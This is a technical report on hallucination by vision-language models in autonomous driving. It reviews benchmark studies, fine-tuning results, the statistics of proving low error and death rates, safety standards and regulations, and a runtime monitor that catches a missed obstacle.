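In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) tested three VLMs with no special training for driving: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open models LLaVA and MiniCPM-V. Each model described 500 front-camera images three times each, in short sentences such as "There are cars." The images came from 20 drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings that includes night and bad weather. Human annotators judged whether each sentence was true, then compared the sentences with Waymo's labels to find road users the models had left out.

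| Model | Captions with no false sentence | Labelled road users missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 22.0% |
| MiniCPM-V | 88% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA | 71.9% | 43.6% |

GPT-4o's captions were almost always true, but they left out more than a fifth of what the labels listed. The figure for MiniCPM-V is probably too high, because the researchers discarded sentences of more than 50 characters and this model often wrote long ones.

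According to the same comparison, none of the models invented any road users. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Waymo's labels, but good labels only make an invented pedestrian easier to spot. LLaVA did invent many fire hydrants and parking meters, which the comparison didn't cover.

A later study from the same group set a much stricter task. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, used 1,000 daytime images of Boston from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The models had to list every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian on the road, once for each one present, and every traffic light with its colour. For each image, the error rate was

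error rate = (objects invented + objects missed) ÷ (all objects in either list)

Suppose there are three cars and a pedestrian on the road, and the model lists two cars and a bus. It has made three errors: it wrongly added the bus and missed a car and the pedestrian. The two lists together contain five different objects, so the error rate is 3/5, or 60%.

| 1,000 images | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 preview |
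|---|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one error | 92.2% | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Average error rate per image | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Objects missed | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

GPT-4o made a false statement in 3% of its captions in one study and got 77% of the images wrong in the other. The images differ, but the gap surely comes mainly from what each study asked the model to do. The caption "There are cars" is true whether the road has two cars or nine, while a list of eight cars is wrong if there are nine. Neither study weighted errors by danger, so the 77% includes images where the model miscounted distant cars as well as any where it missed a pedestrian in front of the car.

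All three models missed more objects than they hallucinated, and GPT-4o missed about 14 for every one it hallucinated. Missing an object is the more worrying error for a car because it leaves less time to brake. GPT-4.5 missed about 500 fewer objects than GPT-4o but hallucinated about 100 more. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Both studies also had a model check descriptions for consistency. In *BetterCheck*, GPT-4o compared each of its sentences with its other captions of the same image and approved 59% of the false sentences. LLaVA approved 75% of its own false sentences. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o checked LLaVA's lists and rejected 305 of the 310 wrong ones, but also 633 of the 690 right ones. Only 78 of LLaVA's lists matched the image perfectly in the main test, so the check must have used a looser definition of "right". A single response took about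 six seconds on average, so this check is too slow for anything urgent.

A model can also give a correct answer without using the image. *DriveBench*, a benchmark that Xie, Kong and colleagues released in 2025, tests VLMs on driving questions with a clear image, a damaged image and no image. The models often gave plausible answers when the image was damaged or missing, apparently drawing on general knowledge and clues in the question. For example, the question "What should the car do at the red light?" states the colour of the light. A high score on such questions doesn't show that the model can tell a red light from a green one in the image.

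### Driving models that did worse than general ones

In the first large comparison of general and driving-tuned models, the driving-tuned models did worse. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested two general VLMs and four fine-tuned for driving on 12,090 closed questions, which have a fixed set of possible answers, about 6,018 scenes from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall, on DriveLM-nuScenes (United States and Singapore), and on CoVLA-mini (Japan).

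| Model | Tuned for driving | All questions | DriveLM-nuScenes | Japan | Japan, with a false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 56.1 | 78.7 | 71.7 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | no | 54.1 | 73.6 | 69.8 | 26.8 |
| Dolphins | yes | 51.1 | 27.7 | 56.2 | 31.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | yes | 46.9 | 68.5 | 53.0 | 7.3 |
| DriveLM-Challenge | yes | 35.5 | 62.8 | 33.7 | 30.5 |
| EM-VLM4AD | yes | 32.9 | 20.0 | 25.3 | 25.4 |

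The last three models were trained on DriveLM-nuScenes, yet both general models beat them even there. This doesn't show that fine-tuning made them worse, because each started from a different and often weaker base model (EM-VLM4AD has only 738 million weights), and Hua and colleagues did not test those base models. Forgetting during fine-tuning may have contributed, but without those tests its effect can't be separated from that of a weak base model.

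The drop in scores outside the training dataset is more informative. DriveLM-Challenge scored 29 points lower on the Japanese questions than on the dataset it trained on, while LLaVA scored only 4 points lower. Part of the gap may arise because the two datasets contain different types of questions. Hua and colleagues also report that the driving models did notably worse than the general ones in a separate test that included rain, snow, fog and darkness.

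For the last column, the researchers put a false statement before each question, such as that only one traffic light is green when two are. DriveLM-Agent's accuracy fell from 53% to 7%, far below random guessing, so it must usually have followed the false statement rather than the image. The general models were vulnerable too. This is a serious weakness for a model that writes down its reasons before choosing a path, because an early false sentence can affect everything after it.

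Hua and colleagues also asked each model whether it was sure of its answer. DriveLM-Challenge, the driving specialist, was wrong and sure on only 1.2% of the questions, compared with 45.5% for LLaVA, but it was rarely sure at all. It got 64.5% of the questions wrong, so it must have been wrong and unsure on about 63.3%. Together with its other published scores, this implies that it was sure of only about 9 answers per hundred, of which 8 were right and 1 was wrong. A car that trusted only those answers would have no answer to use more than 90% of the time.

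### The same models before and after

*DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test because it measured the same models before and after fine-tuning. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", is the engineering term for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as low sun shining into a working camera. The dataset has 1,114 images of difficult conditions like this, with five questions about each. Some questions are closed, such as how many vehicles are visible, and others ask for an explanation or a recommended action.

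The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on about 90% of the images using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. They kept the other 111 images, with 555 questions, for testing. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Closed questions right, before | After | Open-answer grade, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
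| InternVL3, 1 billion weights | 55.7% | 63.5% | 3.84 | 4.30 |
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 58.0% | 64.8% | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 59.1% | 64.5% | 4.79 | 4.62 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion | 57.5% | 64.1% | 4.32 | 4.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 54.1% | 60.1% | 4.76 | 4.61 |

All eight models improved on the closed questions, by between 3 and 8 percentage points. The 11.8% improvement given in the paper's abstract is relative and matches the second model's rise from 58.0% to 64.8%. That model's wrong answers fell from 42 to 35 per hundred. If closed questions are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, there were only about 250 of them, and the second model gained about 17 correct answers. The improvement across all eight models is fairly convincing evidence that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

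Fine-tuning lowered the open-answer grades of the two strongest models, possibly because of the labels. GPT-4-series models and Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions and answers, so a model that already explained scenes well had little to gain from imitating those answers. Human reviewers found errors in 3–4% of a sample of 595. Huang and colleagues then did another round of manual corrections but don't give an error rate for the final version.

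Some of the closed questions come close to measuring hallucination because they are about whether an object exists or how many objects there are. But the published accuracy combines them with questions about type, importance and uncertainty. Readers therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning made the models invent fewer objects, miss fewer, or just get better at rating uncertainty as low, medium or high.

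Huang and colleagues also tried the tuned models on four scenes from Canada and China. In a snowy scene in Waterloo, Ontario, the answer was that snowfall can reduce visibility and hide road markings, which is true of almost any snowy street. In the hardest scene, from a Chinese dashcam, a child was hiding in a flattened box on the road with only part of a foot showing, and the human driver stopped in time. The model mentioned boxes, a bicycle and a cluttered street, but not the child. This is a good example of a response that sounds careful but omits the most important hazard, though one case can't show how often that happens.

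The fastest model took 0.59 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 2.16 seconds on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. A car travelling at 54 km/h covers about 9 metres in 0.59 seconds and about 32 metres in 2.16 seconds.

### Better paths, but no hallucination rate

Papers on models that output a path tend to evaluate the path rather than measure hallucination. In *OpenDriveVLA*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) give hallucination as a reason for their design, which gives the language model separate inputs for each detected road user and for the map. They hoped this would reduce invented objects, but they did not count them. Instead, they report results on nuScenes for how far the planned path is from the human driver's, how often it would hit something, and what share of questions about the scene the model answers correctly.

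Under the more lenient of the two scoring conventions, the version with 7 billion weights planned paths that were on average 0.33 metres from the human's over three seconds, with a collision rate of 0.10%. Training in stages helped, reducing the smallest version's collision rate under the stricter convention from 0.37% with a single stage to 0.26% with all four. The additional stages gave it practice in describing objects, answering driving questions and predicting how others will move.

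These are open-loop results. The model sees a recorded moment and proposes a path, which the researchers compare with what happened, but the car never follows the path. A model can score well on this test without using camera images. Zhou and colleagues' comparison includes Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's own motion. Its paths were 0.78 metres off on average, with a collision rate of 0.38%. ST-P3, a 2022 system that uses cameras, was 2.11 metres off, with a collision rate of 0.71%. Ego-MLP got the better score with no means of detecting a pedestrian, so a good open-loop score is weak evidence that a model has detected one.

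OpenDriveVLA answered 58% of the questions correctly overall. It got 84% right when asked whether an object was present, but only 23% when asked for a count. An untuned LLaVA 1.5 got 46% of the presence questions right, which suggests that training on driving data helps a great deal, although the two models have different designs. But BEVDet+BUTD, a system from 2023, had already reached 83.7% on the presence questions, and increasing OpenDriveVLA from 0.5 to 7 billion weights raised its score on them by only 0.3 points.

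Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 addresses a different fault, in which the model's written reason doesn't match its path. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on driving clips with written reasons, then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same input. They used three rewards. The first was a larger reasoning model's grade for the written reason, and the second depended on the quality of the path. For the third, a program translated the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and gave a reward of 1 if they matched the action in the written reason and 0 if they didn't.

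With this third reward, the model is much less likely to give a reason such as "yielding to the pedestrian" and then plan a path at full speed. Besides the 37% gain in consistency, the researchers report a 45% rise in the grades the larger model gave the reasons.

The grades come closer to measuring hallucination than the consistency reward does, since a reason that cites a nonexistent pedestrian should score badly. But the grades also reflect other qualities and depend on another model's judgement. A car that reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing and brakes still earns the full consistency reward. Neither percentage measures how often the tuned model still cites something that isn't there.

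### Adding language to a planner

Developers could also leave the language component unchanged and give its output to a planner. Greer, Keskar and colleagues tried this in *Vision and Language* (February 2026), using recordings from Waymo. Their planner already received camera images, the car's recent motion and the intended manoeuvre. They added two summaries of the whole scene, each a list of numbers. One came from CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and the other from DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

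The paths got worse, with the average error rising from 1.42 to 2.01 metres over three seconds and from 3.35 to 4.34 metres over five. Scores based on expert ratings of the paths fell from 7.34 to 6.79 overall, and fell in every category of scene listed, including those with pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. Greer and colleagues suggest that such summaries capture what kind of scene it is but not where things are. Because they added both summaries together, the result is evidence against this way of combining them, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the one trained on language or whether other uses of language in planning would also do harm.

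CLIP did somewhat better as an alarm. The researchers compared each video frame with phrases such as "hazard on the road", an approach similar to the one Kodiak describes for its trucks. They tested it on about 200 clips containing hazards and a matching amount of normal driving. The most balanced version raised an alarm in 92% of the hazardous clips and a false alarm in 30% of the normal ones. Two more sensitive versions detected 96% and 99% of the hazards, but both raised false alarms in 66% of the normal clips. The researchers chose the thresholds using labelled clips from the same collection, so performance on new roads could be lower. Wording also mattered a lot, as the score for roadworks nearly halved when "road work ahead" was replaced with "construction zone" and the phrase for a normal road was also changed.

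In a third experiment, OpenEMMA, an open-source planner built around a VLM, had an average path error of 6,201 on scenes from nuScenes. After Greer and colleagues removed the worst 2.5%, about 20 scenes, the average was 2.9. If these distances are in metres, the removed paths were wrong by roughly 250 kilometres on average. A simple check on how far a car can travel in a few seconds would catch errors of that size, but not the planner's other mistakes, such as moving forward at a crosswalk where the car should have stayed still. Giving the model a passenger's instruction to stop corrected the crosswalk mistake, but a driverless car can't rely on a passenger to notice.

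### Choosing the caption that others support

Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, reduced false descriptions without retraining. Their system collects ten captions of the same scene and picks the one that differs least from what the captions have in common.

It first converts each caption into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and stacks the ten lists as the rows of a matrix *M*. It then splits the matrix into two parts:

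*M* = *R* + *E*

*R* uses the smallest number of underlying patterns that still accounts for 95% of the variation in *M* (this is what "low-rank" means). *E* is whatever remains. The score of caption *i* is the length of its row in *E*,

*h*ᵢ = √(Σₖ *E*ᵢₖ²)

and the system picks the caption with the lowest score. If nine captions describe parked cars and the tenth adds a blue bus, the tenth will probably have the most left over.

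Long and colleagues tested three small models on 300 nuScenes images. The models' single captions contained no hallucination in 71%, 71% and 80% of cases. Choosing among ten captions by the same model raised this to 73%, 78% and 81%, and choosing from a pool of all three models' captions raised it to 87%. Having the models debate and revise their captions gave 79–82% and took two to three times as long. The pooled method took 0.84 seconds per scene. The researchers had shrunk the images and chosen settings to provoke errors, so the rates are weak evidence of how these models normally perform.

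The method reduced the share of captions containing a hallucination to 13%, from 20% for the best single model. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot correct an error that all the models share. The method may also discard an outlier caption that matters, such as the only one in ten that mentions a child behind a parked van. The test would not reveal such an omission because it counted only false sentences, and a vague caption may contain none.

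### The lowest error rate these tests could detect

Even if a fine-tuned model had made no mistakes in one of these tests, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent cases. A model with error rate *e* has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of making no errors in *n* cases, and this chance is 5% when *e* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Test | Cases | A perfect result would show a rate below |
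|---|---|---|
| DriveSOTIF | 111 images | 2.7% |
| Low-rank method | 300 images | 1% |
| BetterCheck | 500 images | 0.6% |
| Listing objects in Boston | 1,000 images | 0.3% |
| AutoTrust | 12,090 questions | 0.025% |

The lowest rate in the table, for *AutoTrust*, is one error in about 4,000 questions. Even that is optimistic, because there are about two questions per scene, and a model that misreads a scene may get both wrong. *DriveBench* has more questions, but many are repeats with damaged versions of the same image. Wrong labels raise the limit further, since they make even a perfect model appear to make mistakes.

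Asking more questions about the same recordings would not help much. Most of these studies depend at least partly on nuScenes, which consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. Driving for that long without a dangerous error would show only that a system makes such errors less than about once every two hours, and safety requirements for cars are far stricter than that.

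Rare events are even scarcer. *DriveSOTIF* consists entirely of difficult scenes, but only 111 of its images were for testing, and they came from the same collection as the training images. Its only evidence on new places is the four scenes from Canada and China. The Boston study deliberately excluded night and bad weather. None of the before-and-after results shows that the gain from fine-tuning holds in a city or climate missing from the training data.

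In nearly all of these tests, the model also never drives. If it reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing, it loses a mark or plans a path slightly different from the human's, but the next recorded image stays the same. On a road, the car would brake, the driver behind would react, and the model would have to interpret a scene that its own error had created. The experiment that injected hallucinations into a simulated vehicle allowed for this, but its errors were artificial and chosen by the researchers. Nvidia's researchers did let Alpamayo-R1 drive in simulation, where it had fewer close encounters with other road users than a version that planned paths without written reasons. They did not count the false statements that may have led to those encounters.

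## How reliable must a driving system be, and how could that be shown?

About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driving system has a lower death rate, a developer would need about 250 million miles of driving without a death. The system could achieve a lower rate even if its language model produced false outputs much more often than human drivers cause deaths, as long as the rest of the vehicle corrected nearly all of those errors and few of the uncorrected ones killed anyone.

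### How often people crash

The latest complete figures come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). NHTSA is the US road safety regulator. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles that year, which gives these rates:

| 2024 | Total | Per 100 million miles | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million miles |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million miles |
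| Crashes reported to police | 6.18 million | 188 | 533,000 miles |

The death rate is falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate is usually higher in the second half of a year, so 1.02 is best compared with 1.05, the rate for the first half of 2025.

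The rate varies widely around the national average. In 2025, the estimates ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a robotaxi's record means little unless it is compared with that of people driving on similar roads. Crashes involving drunk drivers accounted for 30% of the deaths in 2024, so a sober driver does better than the average.

Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted and how. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024 including unreported ones, more than twice the police total. A company that logs every minor collision would therefore look worse than it should when compared with police figures. A crash between two cars also counts once in the national total but appears in the record of each car. The 6.18 million reported crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles, so the average vehicle is in a reported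 crash about every 300,000 miles, even though there is only one reported crash for every 533,000 miles driven.

### What the engineering standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic systems, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the design, testing and review must be. At the strictest level, called D, the target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such target for software and instead has requirements for how developers write and test it.

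A model that reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing may have no fault in this sense, because its hardware and code are working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, like those in the *DriveSOTIF* images. Developers who follow it must search for conditions in which a working system is not good enough, including foreseeable misuse by the driver. They must reduce the risk from these conditions and gather evidence that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered.

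UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during the vehicle's use that would show if part of the argument was wrong. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles.

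ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Developers who follow it specify what the component must do, show that the training and test data suit that purpose, analyse the component's errors and keep checking it in use. For a fine-tuned vision-language model, the driving clips and their labels would therefore be part of the safety evidence. None of these three documents sets a maximum hallucination rate.

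Neural networks fit older software standards badly. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Chambers, 2025) reproduces a July 2025 mailing-list exchange in which the safety engineer Peter Ladkin discussed IEC 61508, a general industrial standard that the car industry had found unsuitable before writing ISO 26262. Ladkin said that none of the people he knew on the team revising IEC 61508 could see how a deep neural network would meet its software requirements, and that many of them were working on a separate document about enclosing such networks within critical systems. Les Chambers, another engineer, replied that anyone attempting a safety case for a system containing AI would be brave.

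### What the law requires

Eleven months later, on 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The safety case is central to these rules. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They need evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They must also have audited procedures for managing safety, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform after launch.

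The rules don't convert this into a maximum number of deaths per mile. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, notes that the January draft avoids a single performance threshold. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the "competent and careful human driver" a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. This gives them considerable freedom. For example, a company that compared its system with the average driver would have an easier target than one that chose sober drivers, because the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles would be about 0.83 without the deaths in drunk-driving crashes.

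Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same wording, requiring safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if a person fails to take over after a Level 3 system's takeover request, the car must automatically reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside.

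The UN rules are not yet fully in force. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but one part, a regulation on vehicle approval, has a longer timetable. Countries have six months to object to it under a United Nations notice (2026), and the UN only received the draft on 28 July.

### How many miles without a death?

A safety case that claims a lower death rate than human drivers needs evidence about very rare events. The 3/*n* limit for a perfect test score has an equivalent for miles. If fatal crashes happen independently and kill one person each, a system with a death rate of *r* per mile has a chance of e^(−*rm*) of driving *m* miles without a death. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, that chance must be 5%:

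e^(−*rm*) = 0.05

*m* = −ln 0.05 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

At a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, *m* is 250 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 mph would take nine and a half years to cover that distance. The requirement grows as roads get safer. At the early 2026 rate of 1.02, it is 294 million miles.

Even a system with half the human death rate could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and its chance of having none would be only 22%. One death would not show that the system was worse than people, but the developer would then need about 395 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to reach the same confidence.

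Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a system's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. The developer would need roughly 12 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing, with the same 95% confidence, that the system is better at all. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 144 at the human rate and 115 with the system. In a smaller sample, a 20% gap could easily arise by chance.

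*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, estimates that showing a driving system is reliable would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. It concludes that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before launch. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo's driverless cars have since passed 200 million, but much of that driving came after the company opened its service to the public, so those miles could not have justified opening it.

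Two NASA researchers had described the general problem long before, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). A typical target for systems such as aircraft controls is one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years with a thousand copies running continuously. They also argued that writing several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The death rate for human driving is about one per 2.8 million hours at 30 mph. Matching that rate is about 360 times less demanding than meeting the aircraft target, so a large car fleet can eventually collect the evidence.

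### From miles to decisions

A car travelling at 30 mph takes 120 seconds to cover a mile. If its model makes one decision a second, it makes 120 decisions a mile, or 12 billion in 100 million miles. To match the rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the model can make no more than about one fatal decision in 10 billion.

But most false outputs would not be fatal. Let *u* be the share of false outputs that reach the wheels uncorrected, and *k* the share of those that kill someone. Then

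tolerable rate of false outputs = 1/10,000,000,000 ÷ (*u* × *k*)

The fractions in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any vehicle.

| False outputs that reach the wheels | Of those, fatal | Tolerable false outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1 in 10 billion decisions |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
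| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the car would match the human death rate even if the model produced a false output about every 83 miles, or every 2 hours and 47 minutes. One false output every 83,000 miles would go uncorrected and affect the car's driving. To also match the human rate of police-reported crashes, no more than about one in six of these uncorrected errors could cause such a crash. That may be harder than matching the death rate if many of them make the car brake suddenly in traffic.

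The calculation assigns the whole allowance of deaths to the model's errors, leaving none for other causes such as worn brakes or another driver running a red light. Reserving nine tenths of the allowance for other causes would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth of its value. The two fractions are also averages over different kinds of error. Failing to detect a child is far more likely to cause a death than hallucinating a fire hydrant, so a model whose errors are mostly harmless could meet the overall target but become dangerous if more of its errors were serious ones.

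Rates per decision are also easy to misread. If a model making one decision a second misinterprets a scene for ten seconds, it produces ten false outputs but creates one hazard. If it made ten decisions a second, the allowed rate would become one fatal decision in 100 billion, although the car would be as safe as before. Counting separate errors per mile avoids both problems.

### Why benchmarks are too small

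To show that a model gives fewer than one false output in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent cases without an error. If the model makes no errors in 3,000 cases, its true rate could still be one in 1,000. With the fractions in the table's last row, a model with that rate would cause ten times as many deaths as human drivers. Showing directly that fewer than one decision in 10 billion is fatal would take 30 billion cases.

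A larger benchmark would also need an extremely accurate answer key. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that errs once in 10,000 cases will appear to err about a hundred times as often. The questions would also have to resemble what the car meets on the road, with similar proportions of night driving, snow and unusual events.

A few hundred questions are enough to show that the fine-tuned driving models tested so far often make mistakes. A larger benchmark is needed when a model gets nearly everything right, because a small one can't distinguish a model that is good enough for driving from one that is a thousand times worse.

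Developers can test the model and its safeguards separately. To test the safeguards, they could insert false outputs artificially, which is much faster than waiting for real ones. If the rest of the vehicle corrected all 3,000 false outputs in a test, the share that gets through would probably be below one in 1,000. But real errors may be harder to catch, because the fog or glare that misled the model can also affect the sensors meant to correct it.

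### Could less driving be enough?

A test needs fewer miles if it counts crashes instead of deaths. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a reply to the RAND report. He estimated that about a million miles would give 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year at 10,000 miles each. Using the 2024 figures, the test would take 1.6 million miles without a police-reported crash, or about 4 million without an injury, so his estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

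Bishop relies on crashes because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. This is reasonable for the people inside the car, but 38% of those who died on US roads in 2024 were outside cars and trucks, mostly pedestrians and motorcyclists. The argument also depends on a machine's crashes being about as severe as a person's. About one reported crash in 170 was fatal in 2024. A system that crashed half as often, but whose crashes were four times as likely to be fatal, would easily pass Bishop's test and cause twice as many fatal crashes. Crash counts are good early evidence, but the developer should also compare the speeds and types of the system's crashes with those of human drivers.

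Simulation can produce far more driving than any fleet and can concentrate on rare hazards. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, a thousand simulations of that event provide as many encounters as 100 million miles on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulators and scenario tests as supplements to road testing, and Chambers suggests certifying AI systems partly on how many hours they drive in a simulator without an anomaly.

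But the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces real driving. If its artificial glare never confuses the model and real glare does so once in 50 million miles, a billion simulated miles will not reveal the problem. This is a particular concern for models that interpret images, because small differences between real and simulated images might change their output. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible. Manufacturers could do so by checking whether a simulator correctly predicts the near misses and hard braking seen on real roads, though this is weaker evidence about the rarest events.

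The third argument is that road testing never starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this point against Kalra and Paddock. Nobody would put a vehicle on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the test driving adds to those reasons.

Suppose engineers believe before road testing that there is a 90% chance their system is good, with 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with 3 deaths over the same distance. By Bayes' rule, 89 million miles without a death would reduce the chance that it is bad from 10% to 1%. If they had started with a 50% chance that it was bad, they would have needed 170 million. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if it is sound. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and because confidence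 after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand, an overconfident developer will stop testing too soon.

### What retraining does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. But fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new training data doesn't cover, as the experiments on forgetting showed. A driving model retrained to handle roadworks might become slightly worse at noticing cyclists, so miles driven by the old version don't establish how reliable the new one is.

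Frequent updates make this a serious problem. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day at 30 mph covers about 131 million miles a year and could complete the 250-million-mile test in just under two years. If the company installed a new model every month, each version would drive only 11 million miles. By themselves, 11 million miles without a death show only that the death rate is below about 27 per 100 million miles, which is 23 times the human rate.

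Some of the earlier evidence still counts after a model is changed, because the new version usually resembles the old one. In the example with two possibilities, suppose the engineers have reduced the chance of a bad system to 1% and then fine-tune the model. If there is a 5% chance that fine-tuning turned a good system into a bad one, the overall chance of a bad system rises to about 6%, and they need another 68 million miles without a death to bring it back to 1%. If the chance of damage is only 0.5%, they need 15 million miles.

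So the effort an update requires depends largely on how well the developer can rule out damage to the model's driving before release. Rerunning every earlier simulation and recorded drive is quick compared with road testing, and it would expose many common faults. A fault too rare to appear in those tests might still occur often enough to matter across a large fleet. The developer could limit the harm by giving the new model to a few cars first, or by updating the driving model less often than the cabin assistant. Freezing the model indefinitely isn't safe either, because roads, vehicles and traffic rules change, which makes the evidence from past driving less relevant.

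## Can a safe vehicle be built around a model that hallucinates?

A vehicle can be safe even if its model hallucinates, as long as another part catches the dangerous errors in time and can respond safely. This depends mostly on whether that part fails in different situations from the model. Waymo's driverless cars have injured people far less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, errors that extra sensors may not prevent.

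Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trace phantom braking and sudden swerving to developers who integrate a large model without a robust way to verify its output. There is still little research on the problem. Wu and colleagues searched a computer science bibliography for titles containing both "autonomous driving" and "hallucination" and found two papers. Designers therefore rely largely on older ideas from safety engineering.

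### A lorry that the model overlooks

Suppose a vision-language-action model (VLA) is driving a car at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, and a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane 200 metres ahead. The model mistakes the lorry's white rear doors for bright sky, writes "road clear" and outputs a path at constant speed. Unless something else brakes or steers the car, it hits the lorry eight seconds later.

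The car also has lidar, which supplies its own light, so the bright sky affects it much less. The lidar detects an upright surface in the lane. Radar picks up a strong echo too, but some driver-assistance systems ignore stationary echoes because bridges and road signs also produce them.

A runtime monitor, a separate component that can block the model's output, compares the planned path with these readings ten times a second. It doesn't need to identify the object as a lorry. It only needs a physical rule, such as

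required gap = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*b*) + margin

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *b* is how hard the car can brake. With a delay of half a second, braking at 6 m/s² and a margin of 5 metres, the required gap is about 70 metres. (If the lorry were moving, the rule would subtract the distance the lorry needs to stop.) Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a well-known set of such rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

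The monitor rejects the path after 5.2 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 70 metres. It waits that long because the VLA might still detect the lorry and brake gently, and a monitor that intervened earlier would also reject many good paths.

A second planner then takes over. It can be much simpler than the VLA because it only has to keep an emergency path ready. It brakes at 6 m/s², and the car stops about 5 metres short of the lorry, roughly ten seconds after the model's mistake. Changing lanes might be better if the next lane is empty, but the planner would then have to predict what other drivers will do.

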